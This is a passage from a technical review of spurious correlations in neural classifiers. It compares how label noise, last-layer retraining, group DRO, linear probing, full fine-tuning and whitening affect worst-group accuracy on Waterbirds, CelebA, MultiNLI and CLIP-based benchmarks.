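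These accuracies are not comparable with the usual benchmark figures. Ye and colleagues defined groups by the spurious feature alone, because flipped labels would put images in the wrong groups. Their worst group on Waterbirds therefore contains all the birds on one kind of background, and 78% of those are landbirds. If a model correctly classified 98% of landbirds and 84% of waterbirds on land backgrounds, it would score 95% on that group, but its standard worst-group accuracy could be no higher than 84%. They also balanced the data for the head by background but not by bird type.

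Earlier layers may also still encode the core feature when the score at the last layer drops. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) argues that networks sometimes discard important attributes only towards the last layer. Its classifier, which selects features from all layers, improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

### Label errors that favor the background

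The way Ye and colleagues flipped labels on Waterbirds makes their result look less alarming for ordinary datasets. They had to raise core noise without changing spurious noise. Flipping a landbird's label makes it contradict a land background but agree with a water background, so they flipped equal numbers of landbirds on each background, and did the same for waterbirds.

Only about 240 training images are minority images, which show a bird on the "wrong" background. At 5% core noise, half of these are mislabeled. At 10%, all of them are, so whenever the bird and the background disagree, the label matches the background. It is unsurprising that training on such labels weakens the bird features. The sign change near 5% also makes sense, because above that level most minority images have labels that match the background.

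Annotation errors that affect all images at the same rate can't raise core noise above spurious noise. If an annotator mislabeled a random 10% of Waterbirds, core noise would be 10%, but spurious noise would rise from 5% to 14%, because most of the mislabeled images had a background that matched the true label. For core noise to exceed spurious noise, label errors have to tend to match the spurious cue, as they would if an annotator couldn't make out the bird and guessed from the habitat.

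Biased labels can't have made the network drop core features on the standard Waterbirds, because the backgrounds were added after the birds were labeled. Ye and colleagues measured 42% spurious noise in the standard CelebA, so core noise would have to be very high to exceed it. They reduced the spurious noise to 6% by dropping most of the non-blond women from the training set.

Core noise can come from the images as well as the labels. Qiao and Low (2024) point out in *Understanding Domain Generalization* that information missing from the input acts like label noise. If a bird is too small or blurred to identify, its shape doesn't determine the label, even when the label is correct. Ye and colleagues take the core noise of unmodified Waterbirds to be zero, but their results allow a rough upper limit. A refitted head reached 95.3% average accuracy on test images whose backgrounds carry no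 information about the bird, so the birds must determine at least that share of the labels. If the training images are similar, core noise is at most about 4.7%, just under the 5% spurious noise. The true figure is probably a good deal lower, since some of those errors will be the classifier's.

Uniform label errors can do harm in another way when the dataset is finite and the model is large enough to memorize it. Qiao and Low count the labels that two kinds of linear classifier would have to memorize. One that uses the core feature must memorize every wrong label, and one that uses the spurious feature must memorize every label that the cue gets wrong. The second number is larger by

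n · (1 − γ) · (1 − 2η)

where n is the number of training examples, γ is the majority's share of them and η is the share of flipped labels. For Waterbirds this comes to 240 images without noise and 192 with 10% noise, so the core feature loses a fifth of its advantage. Gradient descent prefers the solution with the smaller weights. If the background takes less weight to use than the bird, the remaining advantage may not be enough.

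Qiao and Low then flipped 10% of the training labels at random and fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 with ERM. Worst-group accuracy dropped from 81.5% to 64.6% on a version of Waterbirds with two training environments, and from 71.7% to 65.4% on a similar version of CelebA. These drops are large, but they were measured on the whole model with its own head, so the core features may have survived. Qiao and Low doubt that their failure condition often holds in practice, because pretrained networks need fewer training steps and so have less time to memorize, and because the spurious feature isn't always the easier one. Gender, for instance, may be harder to recognize than hair color.

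### Strong and simple cues with clean labels

A spurious feature can slow the learning of core features even when the core features determine every label. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained small networks on strings of +1s and −1s. In one task, the label is the product of ten entries, which is hard to learn. The product of four other entries is easier to learn and matches the label 90% of the time. The networks learned the easier product first, which slowed their learning of the harder one.

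The size of the delay follows from a short calculation. Suppose the cue matches the label in a share λ of the examples, and the network already assigns probability λ to the label the cue indicates. Its remaining error is 1 − λ on the examples where the cue is right and λ on the others. Weighted by how common each kind of example is, these errors give the core feature a gradient proportional to 2λ(1 − λ), compared with 1/2 if the cue were uninformative. The cue therefore reduces the gradient to 4λ(1 − λ) of its size with an uninformative cue, which is 36% when λ is 90%, 19% at 95% and 4% at 99%.

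This only delays learning when there is a constant supply of new examples, and Qiu and colleagues' networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly even at 99%. With a limited dataset, slower learning reduced accuracy.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that in an extreme case the delay in learning the core feature can last until training ends. Their core feature is whether two entries have the same sign, and the cue is a single entry. The minority's share of the data shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. Once the network classifies the majority confidently, those examples produce almost no gradient, and the core feature stops growing. Accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, although the same amount of data would be enough to learn the core feature without the cue. In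 their simulations with a large enough fixed minority share, the core feature did catch up later in training.

A network can learn a cue first even when the cue is only slightly stronger than the core feature. In Fazla and Hashemi's theory (*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, 2026), this happens when the cue's strength times (2α − 1) exceeds the core feature's strength, where α is now the majority's share of the data. When that share is 95%, a cue that is 12% stronger than the core feature is learned first. They also tracked a ResNet-50 during training on Waterbirds, feeding it the birds and the backgrounds separately, and its response to the backgrounds settled much sooner than its response to the birds.

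Qiu and colleagues, like LaBonte and Muthukumar, found that the core and spurious features end up in largely separate sets of neurons, and that the spurious ones persist after the network has learned the core feature. Qiu and colleagues also saw signs of this separation in image networks. The separation helps last-layer retraining, which can reduce the weights on the spurious neurons. It also suggests that κ in Ye and colleagues' lower bound may be small in practice, at least when the labels are clean.

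The theory in all three works starts from random weights, so it describes how a network learns a core feature, not how it loses one it learned in pretraining. A network can skip most of the slow phase if it already recognizes bird shapes, but not if it still has to learn its core features from chest X-rays.

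## Separating damaged features from a badly weighted last layer

To find out whether a real network's errors come from its features or its head, one can measure the three worst-group accuracies from the first section: M for the fine-tuned model with its own head, F for its features with a head refitted on balanced held-out data, and P for the original pretrained features with a head refitted the same way. F − M is the accuracy lost because of the head, and P − F is the accuracy lost because of damage to the features.

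### Refitting the head

Most of the refitted heads in this literature come from DFR. Kirichenko and colleagues carry it out in these steps:

1. Fine-tune the whole network on the biased training set with ERM.
2. Discard the head, run the held-out images through the frozen extractor and store their feature vectors.
3. Draw a balanced subset, with all the images of the smallest group and equally many random ones from each other group.
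4. Rescale every feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
5. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the features, with a penalty on the absolute sizes of its weights.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 on ten random subsets and average the ten sets of weights. The average is the new head.

To choose the penalty strength, they fit with each of seven strengths on half of the held-out data, compare worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refit on all the held-out data. Skipping step 1 gives P instead of F.

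The details of the fit can change the result by several points. A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features, while the balanced Waterbirds set has only 532 images. Without the penalty, Kirichenko and colleagues got 87.7% instead of 92.9%. On CelebA, averaging three regressions instead of using one raised the result from 85% to 88.6%. Izmailov and colleagues warn that DFR may not find the best linear head, so the best head could score higher than either F or P. A gap of a few points between F and P may therefore come from the fit rather than the features.

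### The split on Waterbirds

For a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Waterbirds, Izmailov and colleagues measured M = 68.8% and F = 91.1%. With the original ImageNet weights, which had never been trained on Waterbirds, a refitted head reached P = 88.2%. The error of 31.2 points then splits into

31.2 = 11.8 (pretrained features) − 2.9 (fine-tuning) + 22.3 (head)

The last layer accounts for about 22 points, and fine-tuning made the features slightly better. In a second experiment, the fine-tuned features reached 92.9%, so fine-tuning improved them by 4.7 points. Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar split in their own runs, where the last layer accounted for 18.0 points and fine-tuning improved the features by 4.2 points.

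The head's share of the loss is a more robust finding than the improvement in the features. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning under eight combinations of learning rate, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), batch size and image augmentation. M ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%, but F only ranged from 88.0% to 93.1%. The head accounted for a loss of at least 13 points in every run. Compared with their P of 88.7%, however, fine-tuning improved the features by 4.4 points in the best run and damaged them by 0.7 points in the worst. By flipping labels, Ye and colleagues found that the damage can be larger when core noise is high.

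Long training doesn't seem to hurt the features either. Izmailov and colleagues found that F came close to its best value within five epochs (passes through the training data) and then stayed roughly constant, even where M fell.

Better pretraining leaves less for fine-tuning to improve. ConvNeXt Large, a newer image network pretrained on the larger edition of ImageNet, had P = 94.0% and F = 94.3%. A version trained further on the standard ImageNet had M = 88.9% and F = 97.2%, so the head still lowered its accuracy by 8.3 points. Because pretrained features do well on Waterbirds, Izmailov and colleagues advise against using it as the main test of feature learning.

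### Datasets where fine-tuning improves the features more

The table gives all three accuracies for three datasets. The ResNet-50 rows come from Kirichenko et al. and the others from Izmailov et al. DeBERTa is a newer language model than BERT.

| Dataset and network | M | F | P | Loss due to the head (F − M) | Damage to the features (P − F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 74.9 | 92.9 | 88.7 | 18.0 | −4.2 |
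| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 46.9 | 88.3 | 73.1 | 41.4 | −15.2 |
| MultiNLI, BERT-Base | 66.1 | 73.8 | 37.4 | 7.7 | −36.4 |
| MultiNLI, DeBERTa-Large | 81.2 | 84.8 | 61.8 | 3.6 | −23.0 |

On CelebA, the last layer lowers accuracy by 41 points, although fine-tuning on the same biased data improved the features by 15 points. Izmailov and colleagues measured a similar loss of 45 points. They also found that a larger pretrained network, ConvNeXt XLarge, reached P = 88.3% on CelebA, about the same as the ResNet-50 after fine-tuning.

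On MultiNLI, BERT's P of 37.4% is close to the 33% that guessing among three labels would give, but BERT may still have had relevant knowledge that a linear classifier couldn't decode. Its pretraining didn't require its final features to be arranged so that such a classifier could tell whether one sentence contradicts another. Fine-tuning may have done more to make that knowledge linearly decodable than to add to it. It also made negation words easier to decode, from 69.9% to 83.6%.

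Izmailov and colleagues extended the test to satellite images and chest X-rays. The satellite dataset, FMoW, covers 62 types of buildings and land use, and its groups are five world regions. The X-ray task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the spurious feature is a chest drain, which treats the condition. They trained 40 models on each dataset, and F was higher than P for every model.

On FMoW, refitting the head raised worst-region accuracy from 31.4% to 41.6%. Part of this gain comes from adapting to change over time rather than correcting a bias toward the larger regions, because the held-out and test images are from later years than the training images. A model trained to improve worst-region accuracy gained nearly as much from refitting (33.1% to 42.5%), which suggests that much of the gain is due to the newer images. After refitting, the worst-region error is still 58%. The split attributes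 all of this error to the pretrained representation because the pretrained features do worse still, but telling 62 classes apart in satellite images is also difficult.

For the X-rays, the measure is AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one (50% is guessing). The lower of the AUCs for patients with and without a drain rose from 68.8% to 71.6%. This understates what a better head could do. The data contain no known healthy patients with a drain, so Izmailov and colleagues could not build a balanced set and fitted the new head on all the held-out images, where the drain still helps predict illness.

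### What group DRO changes

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) trains on the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. It needs a group label for every training example. Since it updates all the weights, one might expect it to produce better core features than ERM. Izmailov and colleagues checked this by refitting the heads of both kinds of model, with these worst-group accuracies:

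| Dataset | ERM, own head | ERM, refitted head | Group DRO, own head | Group DRO, refitted head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.8 | 91.1 | 90.7 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | 44.0 | 89.4 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| MultiNLI | 67.5 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| CivilComments | 61.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 | 77.3 |

The group DRO models do far better than the ERM models on three of the four datasets when each model keeps its own head. With refitted heads, the two methods are within two points of each other on every dataset, and ERM is ahead on two. Group DRO therefore mainly improves the head. The comparison even favoured group DRO, because Izmailov and colleagues tuned its settings and stopping point for worst-group accuracy but did not do the same for ERM.

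*BiasFlow* (Deng, Lin and Yang, 2026) ran the reverse test on CelebA. They froze the extractor of a group DRO model with a worst-group accuracy of 86.3% and trained a new head on the original biased data. Worst-group accuracy dropped to 40.7%, almost the same as the 40.0% they got with an ERM extractor. A separate classifier could still decode gender from the group DRO features with 92.5% accuracy. The original head had made little harmful use of gender even though it was available, so being able to decode a cue from the features is weak evidence that the model relies on it.

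However, Deng and colleagues made features more resistant by adding a training penalty that pulls together the average features of men and women with the same hair colour. A new head trained on the biased data then reached 64.1%. This resistance is different from F, which measures how good the features are for a head fitted on balanced data.

### Core features in models that fail on minority examples

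Kirichenko and colleagues also looked for core features in models that get most or all minority examples wrong. In one test, which needs no new head, they made versions of Waterbirds with different correlation strengths, fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on each, and tested each model on normal images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, normal images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
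|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches the bird in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches the bird in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The model trained without minority examples does almost as well on grey backgrounds as one trained only on such images, so its own last layer gives the bird enough weight to classify it when no background interferes. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the model's score for a class is roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. A misleading background can therefore outweigh a bird the model would otherwise classify correctly. Since ImageNet pretraining already provides good bird features, the experiment mostly shows that these features survive fine-tuning on biased data, not that such data can teach them.

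The second experiment used a small network with no pretraining, so it had to learn the core feature from the biased data. The images were coloured handwritten digits in five classes, and the colour matched the class in a given share of the training images.

| Share of training images with matching colour | Worst-group accuracy, own head | Worst-group accuracy, refitted head |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1 | 93.8 |
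| 90% | 66.0 | 92.6 |
| 95% | 40.8 | 91.6 |
| 99.5% | 0.0 | 80.4 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 77.3 |

At 99.5% correlation, the model misclassifies its entire worst group, yet a new head trained on the same features classifies at least 80% of every group correctly. A strong spurious cue still damages the features. Compared with the 94.5% worst-group accuracy of a network trained without the correlation, refitting the head leaves a loss of about 3 points at 95% correlation and 14 points at 99.5%.

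High decoded accuracy doesn't prove that a network learned the core feature, because features it learned for another purpose may also encode it. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on three versions of Dominoes. The top half of each image shows a 0 or a 1. The bottom half, which is harder to classify, shows a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the version. As a control, they trained a network on the top half alone and then refitted its head to classify the bottom half. This control reached 92.5% on the digits, 92.1% on the clothes and 61.4% on the vehicles.

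When the two halves always matched in training, the full models had a worst-group accuracy of 0% with their own heads. Decoding the bottom half gave 99% on the digits, clearly better than the control. On clothes and vehicles, decoding was only about as good as the control, so there is no evidence that the network learned anything about the core feature in those two cases. At correlations of 95% and 99%, decoding beat the control on all three versions. A few minority examples in training therefore seem to help a great deal in learning core features from scratch, even when the model's own predictions on such examples remain poor.

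### Unequal spread within a class

Refitting the head may not help a group whose features are too spread out. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) measured this spread in networks fine-tuned with balanced classes. For each group, it took the largest eigenvalue of the feature covariance matrix, which is the variance in the direction where the group's features vary most. It then divided the minority group's eigenvalue by that of the majority group in the same class.

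The ratio was at least 1 for every class in all four standard benchmarks, except in one CelebA run. In 9 of 12 runs, the class with the largest ratio also had the largest accuracy gap between its groups, compared with the five or six runs expected by chance. However, the group with the largest spread was not always the one with the lowest accuracy.

A wide spread could cause errors that no linear head can avoid. If two groups have the same average features, more examples from the more variable group will fall on the wrong side of the boundary. These errors would lower F and so count against the features. But the spread may also lie in directions that a good head ignores, and LaBonte and colleagues did not refit the heads to check. They also measured the networks only after fine-tuning, so the difference in spread may have existed beforehand. In addition, the largest eigenvalue tends to be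 overestimated when a group has few examples and many features. This could matter for the 56 waterbirds on land, but much less for CivilComments, whose smallest group has over 12,000 training examples.

### Does the extra data explain the gain?

The refitted head has an advantage over the original one because it learns from held-out examples that the original never saw. F − M might therefore reflect more data rather than a badly weighted head. Kirichenko and colleagues ran a version of DFR that fits the head on a balanced subset of the training set itself, and used the held-out data only for tuning. Here is how much of the gain remained:

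| Dataset | Gain with held-out data | Gain with training data only |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 18.0 | 15.3 |
| CelebA | 41.4 | 33.8 |
| MultiNLI | 8.8 | 5.6 |
| CivilComments | 14.5 | 2.4 |

More than 80% of the gain on both image datasets is possible without new images. CivilComments is the exception, and one likely reason is that the extractor has already fitted the minority training examples. Their features would then look cleaner than those of new examples, and a head fitted on them would learn the wrong weights. When Kirichenko and colleagues left the minority groups out of the extractor's training and used them only for the head, accuracy rose from 58.0% to 66.5% on CivilComments and from 80.7% to 89.0% on CelebA. The head benefits from examples the extractor hasn't seen, even if the total number of examples stays the same.

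Hill and colleagues controlled for the amount of data more strictly. They gave the ordinary model the held-out examples as extra training data and varied the ratio of minority to majority examples in both stages, from 1:20 to 1:1. Refitting gave a significant gain only if the held-out data were better balanced than the training set. At a given ratio, refitting only the head gave similar worst-group accuracy to training the whole network. If biased training had badly damaged the features, training the whole network on balanced data should have done much better.

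Kirichenko and colleagues got worse results when they skipped the biased training set and fine-tuned all the weights of the pretrained network on only the balanced held-out images. This gave 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, compared with 92.9% and 88.3% for DFR. The balanced CelebA set has only 728 images, while the training set has 162,770, so it isn't surprising that the larger set produces better features despite its bias.

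### What a linear head can read

A more flexible classifier might find core information that the linear one behind F and P misses. Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether retraining more of the network on the balanced held-out data would help. Retraining the last two layers gave 93.1% on Waterbirds, the same as retraining only the last layer, and 87.2% on CelebA, compared with 88.3% for the last layer alone. Retraining the whole last block of layers was worse on both, at 90.7% and 83.0%. These results show no sign of core information that the linear classifier misses, but they aren't strong evidence that there is none, because a few hundred images are too few to train that many weights well.

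The refitted head may also keep using the cue. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that models remain susceptible to spurious correlations after DFR, so some of the error that remains after refitting may still come from the head. Each of the three accuracies is also for the worst group, which may differ between them. If a new head reduces errors on waterbirds on land, landbirds on water may become the worst group, and F − M can then understate the gain for waterbirds on land.

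### How much depends on the pretrained model

The split is specific to one pretrained network, and another can give quite different numbers on the same data. Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 from five starting points and refitted the last layer each time. DINO, SimCLR and Barlow Twins are pretraining methods that use no labels. The table gives F, with AUC for the X-rays.

| Starting weights | Waterbirds | CelebA | FMoW | Chest X-rays |
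|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56 | 86 | 28 | 69 |
| ImageNet with labels | 94 | 88 | 44 | 73 |
| DINO | 89 | 89 | 40 | 74 |
| SimCLR | 85 | 89 | 41 | 72 |
| Barlow Twins | 88 | 87 | 45 | 68 |

On Waterbirds, the choice of pretraining method changes F by up to 9 points, about twice as much as fine-tuning does in the ResNet-50 experiments above. Without pretraining, F falls to 56%, because 4,795 images are not enough to learn good bird features. On CelebA, which has 34 times as many training images, starting from random weights lowers F by only a few points.

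Rescaling, like rotation, can move the features a long way without harming them, so distances can't replace these accuracies. Deng and colleagues point out that the head can compensate for a change of scale. For instance, doubling every feature and halving the head's weights quadruples the squared distances between feature vectors but leaves every output the same.

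## Linear probing and full fine-tuning trained on the same biased data

Without balanced held-out data, a developer can't refit the head as DFR does and can only choose which weights to train on the biased set. Linear probing leaves the pretrained features unchanged, but it trains the head on the same biased examples used in full fine-tuning. How much the head relies on the spurious feature depends largely on what the frozen features contain.

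### Photographs with matching digits

Trivedi and colleagues compared the methods on Dominoes at all three correlation levels, starting from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet with MoCo-v2, a method that uses no labels. They tested each model on photographs from STL, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10, once with the digits still correlated with the photographs and once with random digits. The percentages are averages over three runs:

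| Method | 95%, correlated test | 95%, random test | 99%, correlated test | 99%, random test | 100%, correlated test | 100%, random test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 98.1 | 60.2 | 99.3 | 36.3 | 97.9 | 27.0 |
| Linear probing | 91.6 | 79.1 | 93.9 | 78.6 | 95.1 | 77.0 |
| LP-FT | 97.9 | 84.2 | 94.8 | 78.1 | 95.9 | 75.5 |
| Training without pretraining | 91.2 | 18.2 | 96.0 | 12.0 | 94.4 | 10.6 |

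A model that used only the digit would score 10% on the random test, because one digit in ten matches by chance. The network without pretraining scores close to that. Pretraining helps the fine-tuned network, but its accuracy falls from 60% to 27% as the correlation rises, while the probe's stays between 77% and 79%. LP-FT is the best method at 95% correlation but slightly worse than the probe at the two higher levels.

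The spurious feature matches the label by chance in some of the random test's images, which inflates the fine-tuned network's accuracy. If, at 100% correlation, each model classifies these images as well as those in the correlated test, the fine-tuned network gets only 19% of the conflicting images right, compared with 75% for the probe.

Fine-tuning beat probing whenever the digits stayed correlated, so a developer who compared them on validation data with the same bias would choose fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also did better on ordinary CIFAR-10 images without digits, where, starting from the same pretrained network, it averaged 87.5% on two shifted test sets, compared with 81.9% for probing. The digits therefore account for fine-tuning's poor results on the random test.

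These scores measure reliance, because each model used the head it had learned from the biased data. They don't show that fine-tuning erased information about the photograph from the features. In the coloured-digit experiment of Kirichenko and colleagues, a new head raised a network's worst-group accuracy from 0% to 77%. The fine-tuned Dominoes network might improve as much with a new head, or it might have lost core information. Finding out would require refitting the heads on randomly paired images.

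### How fine-tuning can strengthen a weak cue

The linear model of Kumar and colleagues suggests why the two methods differ so much on Dominoes. In the earlier example with one core and one spurious feature of equal strength, which always agree in training, both methods end with weights of (0.5, 0.5) and output 0 when the features conflict. Now let the frozen features represent the core property with strength 1 and the cue with strength s. Many heads fit the training data, and gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest weights. That head weights each feature in proportion to its strength, so its output on a conflicting example with target 1 is

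(1 − s²) / (1 + s²)

This is 0.6 if the cue is half as strong as the core feature, 0 if they are equally strong, and −0.6 if the cue is twice as strong. A probe thus depends on how strong the cue is relative to the core feature in the frozen features, and it gets every conflicting example wrong if the cue is stronger.

Fine-tuning depends on the raw input as well. Each update to the extractor has the form v xᵀ, so it adds a multiple of the input x to the overall predictor. If pretraining had suppressed a cue that is strong in the input, these updates bring it back. The table gives the output on a conflicting example for three strengths of the cue in the input, assuming that the pretrained extractor has always reduced it to half the strength of the core feature:

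| Strength of the cue in the input, relative to the core property | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.60 | −0.13 |

Dominoes plausibly resembles the lower rows. A handwritten digit is easy to recognize from the pixels, but a network pretrained on photographs probably does not represent it strongly. The digits still affect the probe, whose accuracy at 100% correlation is 18 points lower with random digits than with correlated ones.

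### Why probes prefer directions with high variance

Real features have thousands of dimensions, and real training sets usually contain some minority examples. Holstege and colleagues analyze what a probe does in that case. If a linear classifier can separate the training classes perfectly, logistic regression without any penalty converges towards the max-margin classifier. This is the classifier with the smallest weights w that satisfies

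y · (w · x) ≥ 1

for every training example x, where the label y is 1 or −1. One can split w into the directions along which the features vary independently. Let λ_k be the variance in direction k, and v_k the weight in that direction multiplied by the standard deviation, which measures its typical effect on the output. Then

|w|² = Σ v_k² / λ_k

Gradient descent favors small weights even without a penalty, so the preference for high-variance directions that Holstege and colleagues derive for penalized heads also appears in unpenalized ones.

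They also found this preference in the features of real networks, where a few directions held much of the variance and the ordinary probe relied mostly on those. Relying on them is harmful only if they carry the spurious feature, which the theory can't establish for a particular dataset.

### Whitening

Whitening removes this preference by giving every direction the same variance, and it requires no group labels or knowledge of the cue. Standardization is more common, but it rescales each feature separately. Because features are usually correlated, some directions still have far more variance than others.

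Holstege and colleagues calculate how much each feature in their artificial data affects the output of a whitened max-margin classifier, in the limit of many examples and even more noise coordinates. In their simulation, the cue matches the label in 90% of examples, and both features have a little noise. Their formula gives an effect of 0.97 for the core feature and 0.02 for the cue, regardless of the cue's scale.

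The same formula gives effects of 0.83 and 0.16 for a 99% correlation. Both effects approach 0.50 as the correlation approaches 100%, which is the (0.5, 0.5) solution again. Whitening removes the advantage of a large scale, but only minority examples can show which feature is right.

For the real benchmarks, Holstege and colleagues fitted heads on the biased training sets, weighting the classes equally but using no group labels. On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over untreated features and by 23.6 points over standardized ones, so standardizing was about ten points worse than leaving the features untreated. Whitening also improved accuracy significantly on CelebA, but did not change it significantly on MultiNLI. They suggest that negation words may not be a simple feature, and that a classifier may need them to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

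However, these heads used features from networks already fine-tuned on each benchmark. Such networks may represent the background more strongly than a purely pretrained network, so the gain from whitening could differ for an ordinary linear probe.

Whitening can also backfire when there are about as many features as examples. Some directions then have almost no measured variance, and rescaling them amplifies noise. In the simulation, plain whitening did poorly in this case. Holstege and colleagues avoid the problem by correcting the variance estimates.

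### Frozen features on the group benchmarks

A probe can do very well on Waterbirds if the pretrained network is good enough. In *You Only Need a Good Embeddings Extractor to Fix Spurious Correlations*, Mehta, Albiero and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on features from a large pretrained network and reached up to 90% worst-group accuracy without using group labels in training. They report 89% for group DRO, which needs those labels, and 72% for standard training. The frozen ConvNeXt features in the previous section reached 94% with a balanced head, so a head trained on biased data may lose only a few points on this dataset when the features are strong.

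Results with CLIP are less encouraging. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, compare a linear probe with an adapter, a small trainable network on top of the frozen one. Both learned from biased data by ERM. CLIP can also classify images without any training on the task, by comparing each image with a text description of every class, which is known as zero-shot classification. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, report zero-shot results for the same version of CLIP, ViT-L/14. These are the worst-group accuracies, including those on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs with differing backgrounds:

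| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 35.2 | 72.8 | – |
| Linear probe | 65.9 | 28.3 | 84.6 |
| Adapter | 79.3 | 54.4 | 90.6 |

On CelebA, training a linear head on biased data lowered worst-group accuracy by 44 points compared with no training. The features were the same in both cases, so feature distortion can't be the cause. But gender may not explain the whole drop, because only 15% of the training images show blond people, and a head trained on this data also learns that blond hair is rare. On Waterbirds, training the head helped a great deal.

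The probe also scored lower on CelebA (28.3%) than the fully fine-tuned ResNet-50s in earlier sections (41% to 47%), although CLIP is a much stronger network. The adapter trained more weights than the probe and beat it on all three datasets, so training fewer weights doesn't always make a model rely less on the cue.

Some of the reliance on backgrounds exists before any training on the task. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested CLIP on Waterbirds and found that it recognized 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% of those on land. It recognized 99.1% of landbirds on land and 90.5% of those on water. Even the lowest of these figures is twice the zero-shot result in the table, so zero-shot scores depend heavily on details like the version of CLIP and the wording of the class descriptions.

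A fair comparison between a CLIP probe and full fine-tuning is harder to find. *Controllable Prompt Tuning For Balancing Group Distributional Robustness* (2024) lists worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds of 77.1% and 89.7% for two versions of "fine-tuned CLIP", and 63.0% and 76.1% for the matching adapters. The 89.7% model trained only 786,432 weights, a small fraction of a large CLIP model and not many more than the adapter's 524,288, so its higher accuracy is not clear evidence in favor of full fine-tuning.

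The training loss may also differ. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) has a baseline of the same name that is trained to match images with text, while its ERM baseline is trained to predict the label. If the figures above come from the same kind of baseline, the gap could be due to the loss rather than to which weights were trained.

In a better test, Zhu and colleagues trained CLIP with their method, which infers the groups and corrects for their sizes. Training only a linear layer worked about as well as full fine-tuning. CLIP's frozen features therefore seem to contain most of the core information that fine-tuning could supply for these datasets. The probe's low scores under ERM come mainly from how its head learned to use those features.

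Probes do even worse when the training set contains no minority examples. Păduraru and colleagues removed the minority groups and trained linear heads on frozen CLIP features. Worst-group accuracy was 43.2% on Waterbirds, 9.6% on CelebA and 18.6% on CivilComments, all below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. The Dominoes probe trained at 100% correlation also had no conflicting examples in its training data, but it did far better. CLIP's features evidently represent gender and backgrounds strongly enough for a head to use them in place of the core feature.

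### Spurious cues shared by probes and fully trained networks

Păduraru and colleagues also use probes to identify spurious cues by name. Their method, BEE, trains a linear layer on CLIP's image features, with each class's weights starting as CLIP's representation of the class name. CLIP represents images and text in the same space, so BEE can compare a class's trained weights with the representation of any word or phrase. It takes candidate phrases from captions of the training images, drops those that describe a class, and looks for phrases much closer to one class's weights than to another's.

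For the ImageNet class "fire truck", one such phrase was "firemen". The researchers tested it by generating 1,000 images for each of two prompts and checking them by hand. With a prompt for a peafowl alone, the probe recognized the peafowl in every image. With a prompt for firemen and a peafowl, it recognized the peafowl in only 5.3% of the images and classified 93.4% as fire trucks, although none contained a fire truck.

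They conclude that such cues persist after full fine-tuning, but their evidence comes from other networks trained on ImageNet, not from fully fine-tuning the same CLIP model. A ResNet-50's accuracy on the peafowl images dropped from 100% to 30.1% when firemen were present, and a large vision transformer's dropped to 55.9%. A ResNet-50 with newer weights still reached 80.1%. Since these networks were trained independently of CLIP, the association between firemen and fire trucks probably comes from the ImageNet photographs.

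The same tests cover six networks in two versions each, which allows a closer comparison of probing and fine-tuning. All six were pretrained on photographs with hashtags. One version has a linear classifier trained on the frozen features, and the other was fully fine-tuned on ImageNet. Averaged over the six networks, the accuracies are:

| Generated images | Linear classifier | Full fine-tuning |
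|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | 100 | 100 |
| Peafowl with firemen | 90 | 97 |
| Bernese mountain dog | 100 | 90 |
| Bernese mountain dog near shrimp and pasta | 88 | 76 |

The firemen cue lowered scores by 10 points for the linear classifiers and 3 for the fine-tuned networks, while the shrimp cue lowered them by 12 points for the linear classifiers and 14 for the fine-tuned networks. Freezing the features therefore gave no consistent protection. Two cues are too few to show which method is better in general, and the fine-tuned networks also take larger images as input, which could affect their scores.

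### When probing does better

Linear probing is most likely to succeed when the frozen features represent the core property strongly and the cue weakly. Dominoes seems to meet both conditions, while CLIP on CelebA seems to fail the second. Results also depend on the version of the pretrained model. *FairerCLIP* (2024) attributes its weaker results with CLIP ResNet-50 to features that contain less information about the target than those of CLIP ViT-L/14.

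The task must also need few new features. Trivedi and colleagues measured how far LP-FT changed the features on three ordinary datasets, using a similarity score that equals 1 if the old and new features are the same apart from rotation and overall scale. The table compares this score with the accuracy of probing and fine-tuning on shifted test data:

| Dataset | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | Similarity of LP-FT features to pretrained ones |
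|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 81.2 | 71.7 | 0.99 |
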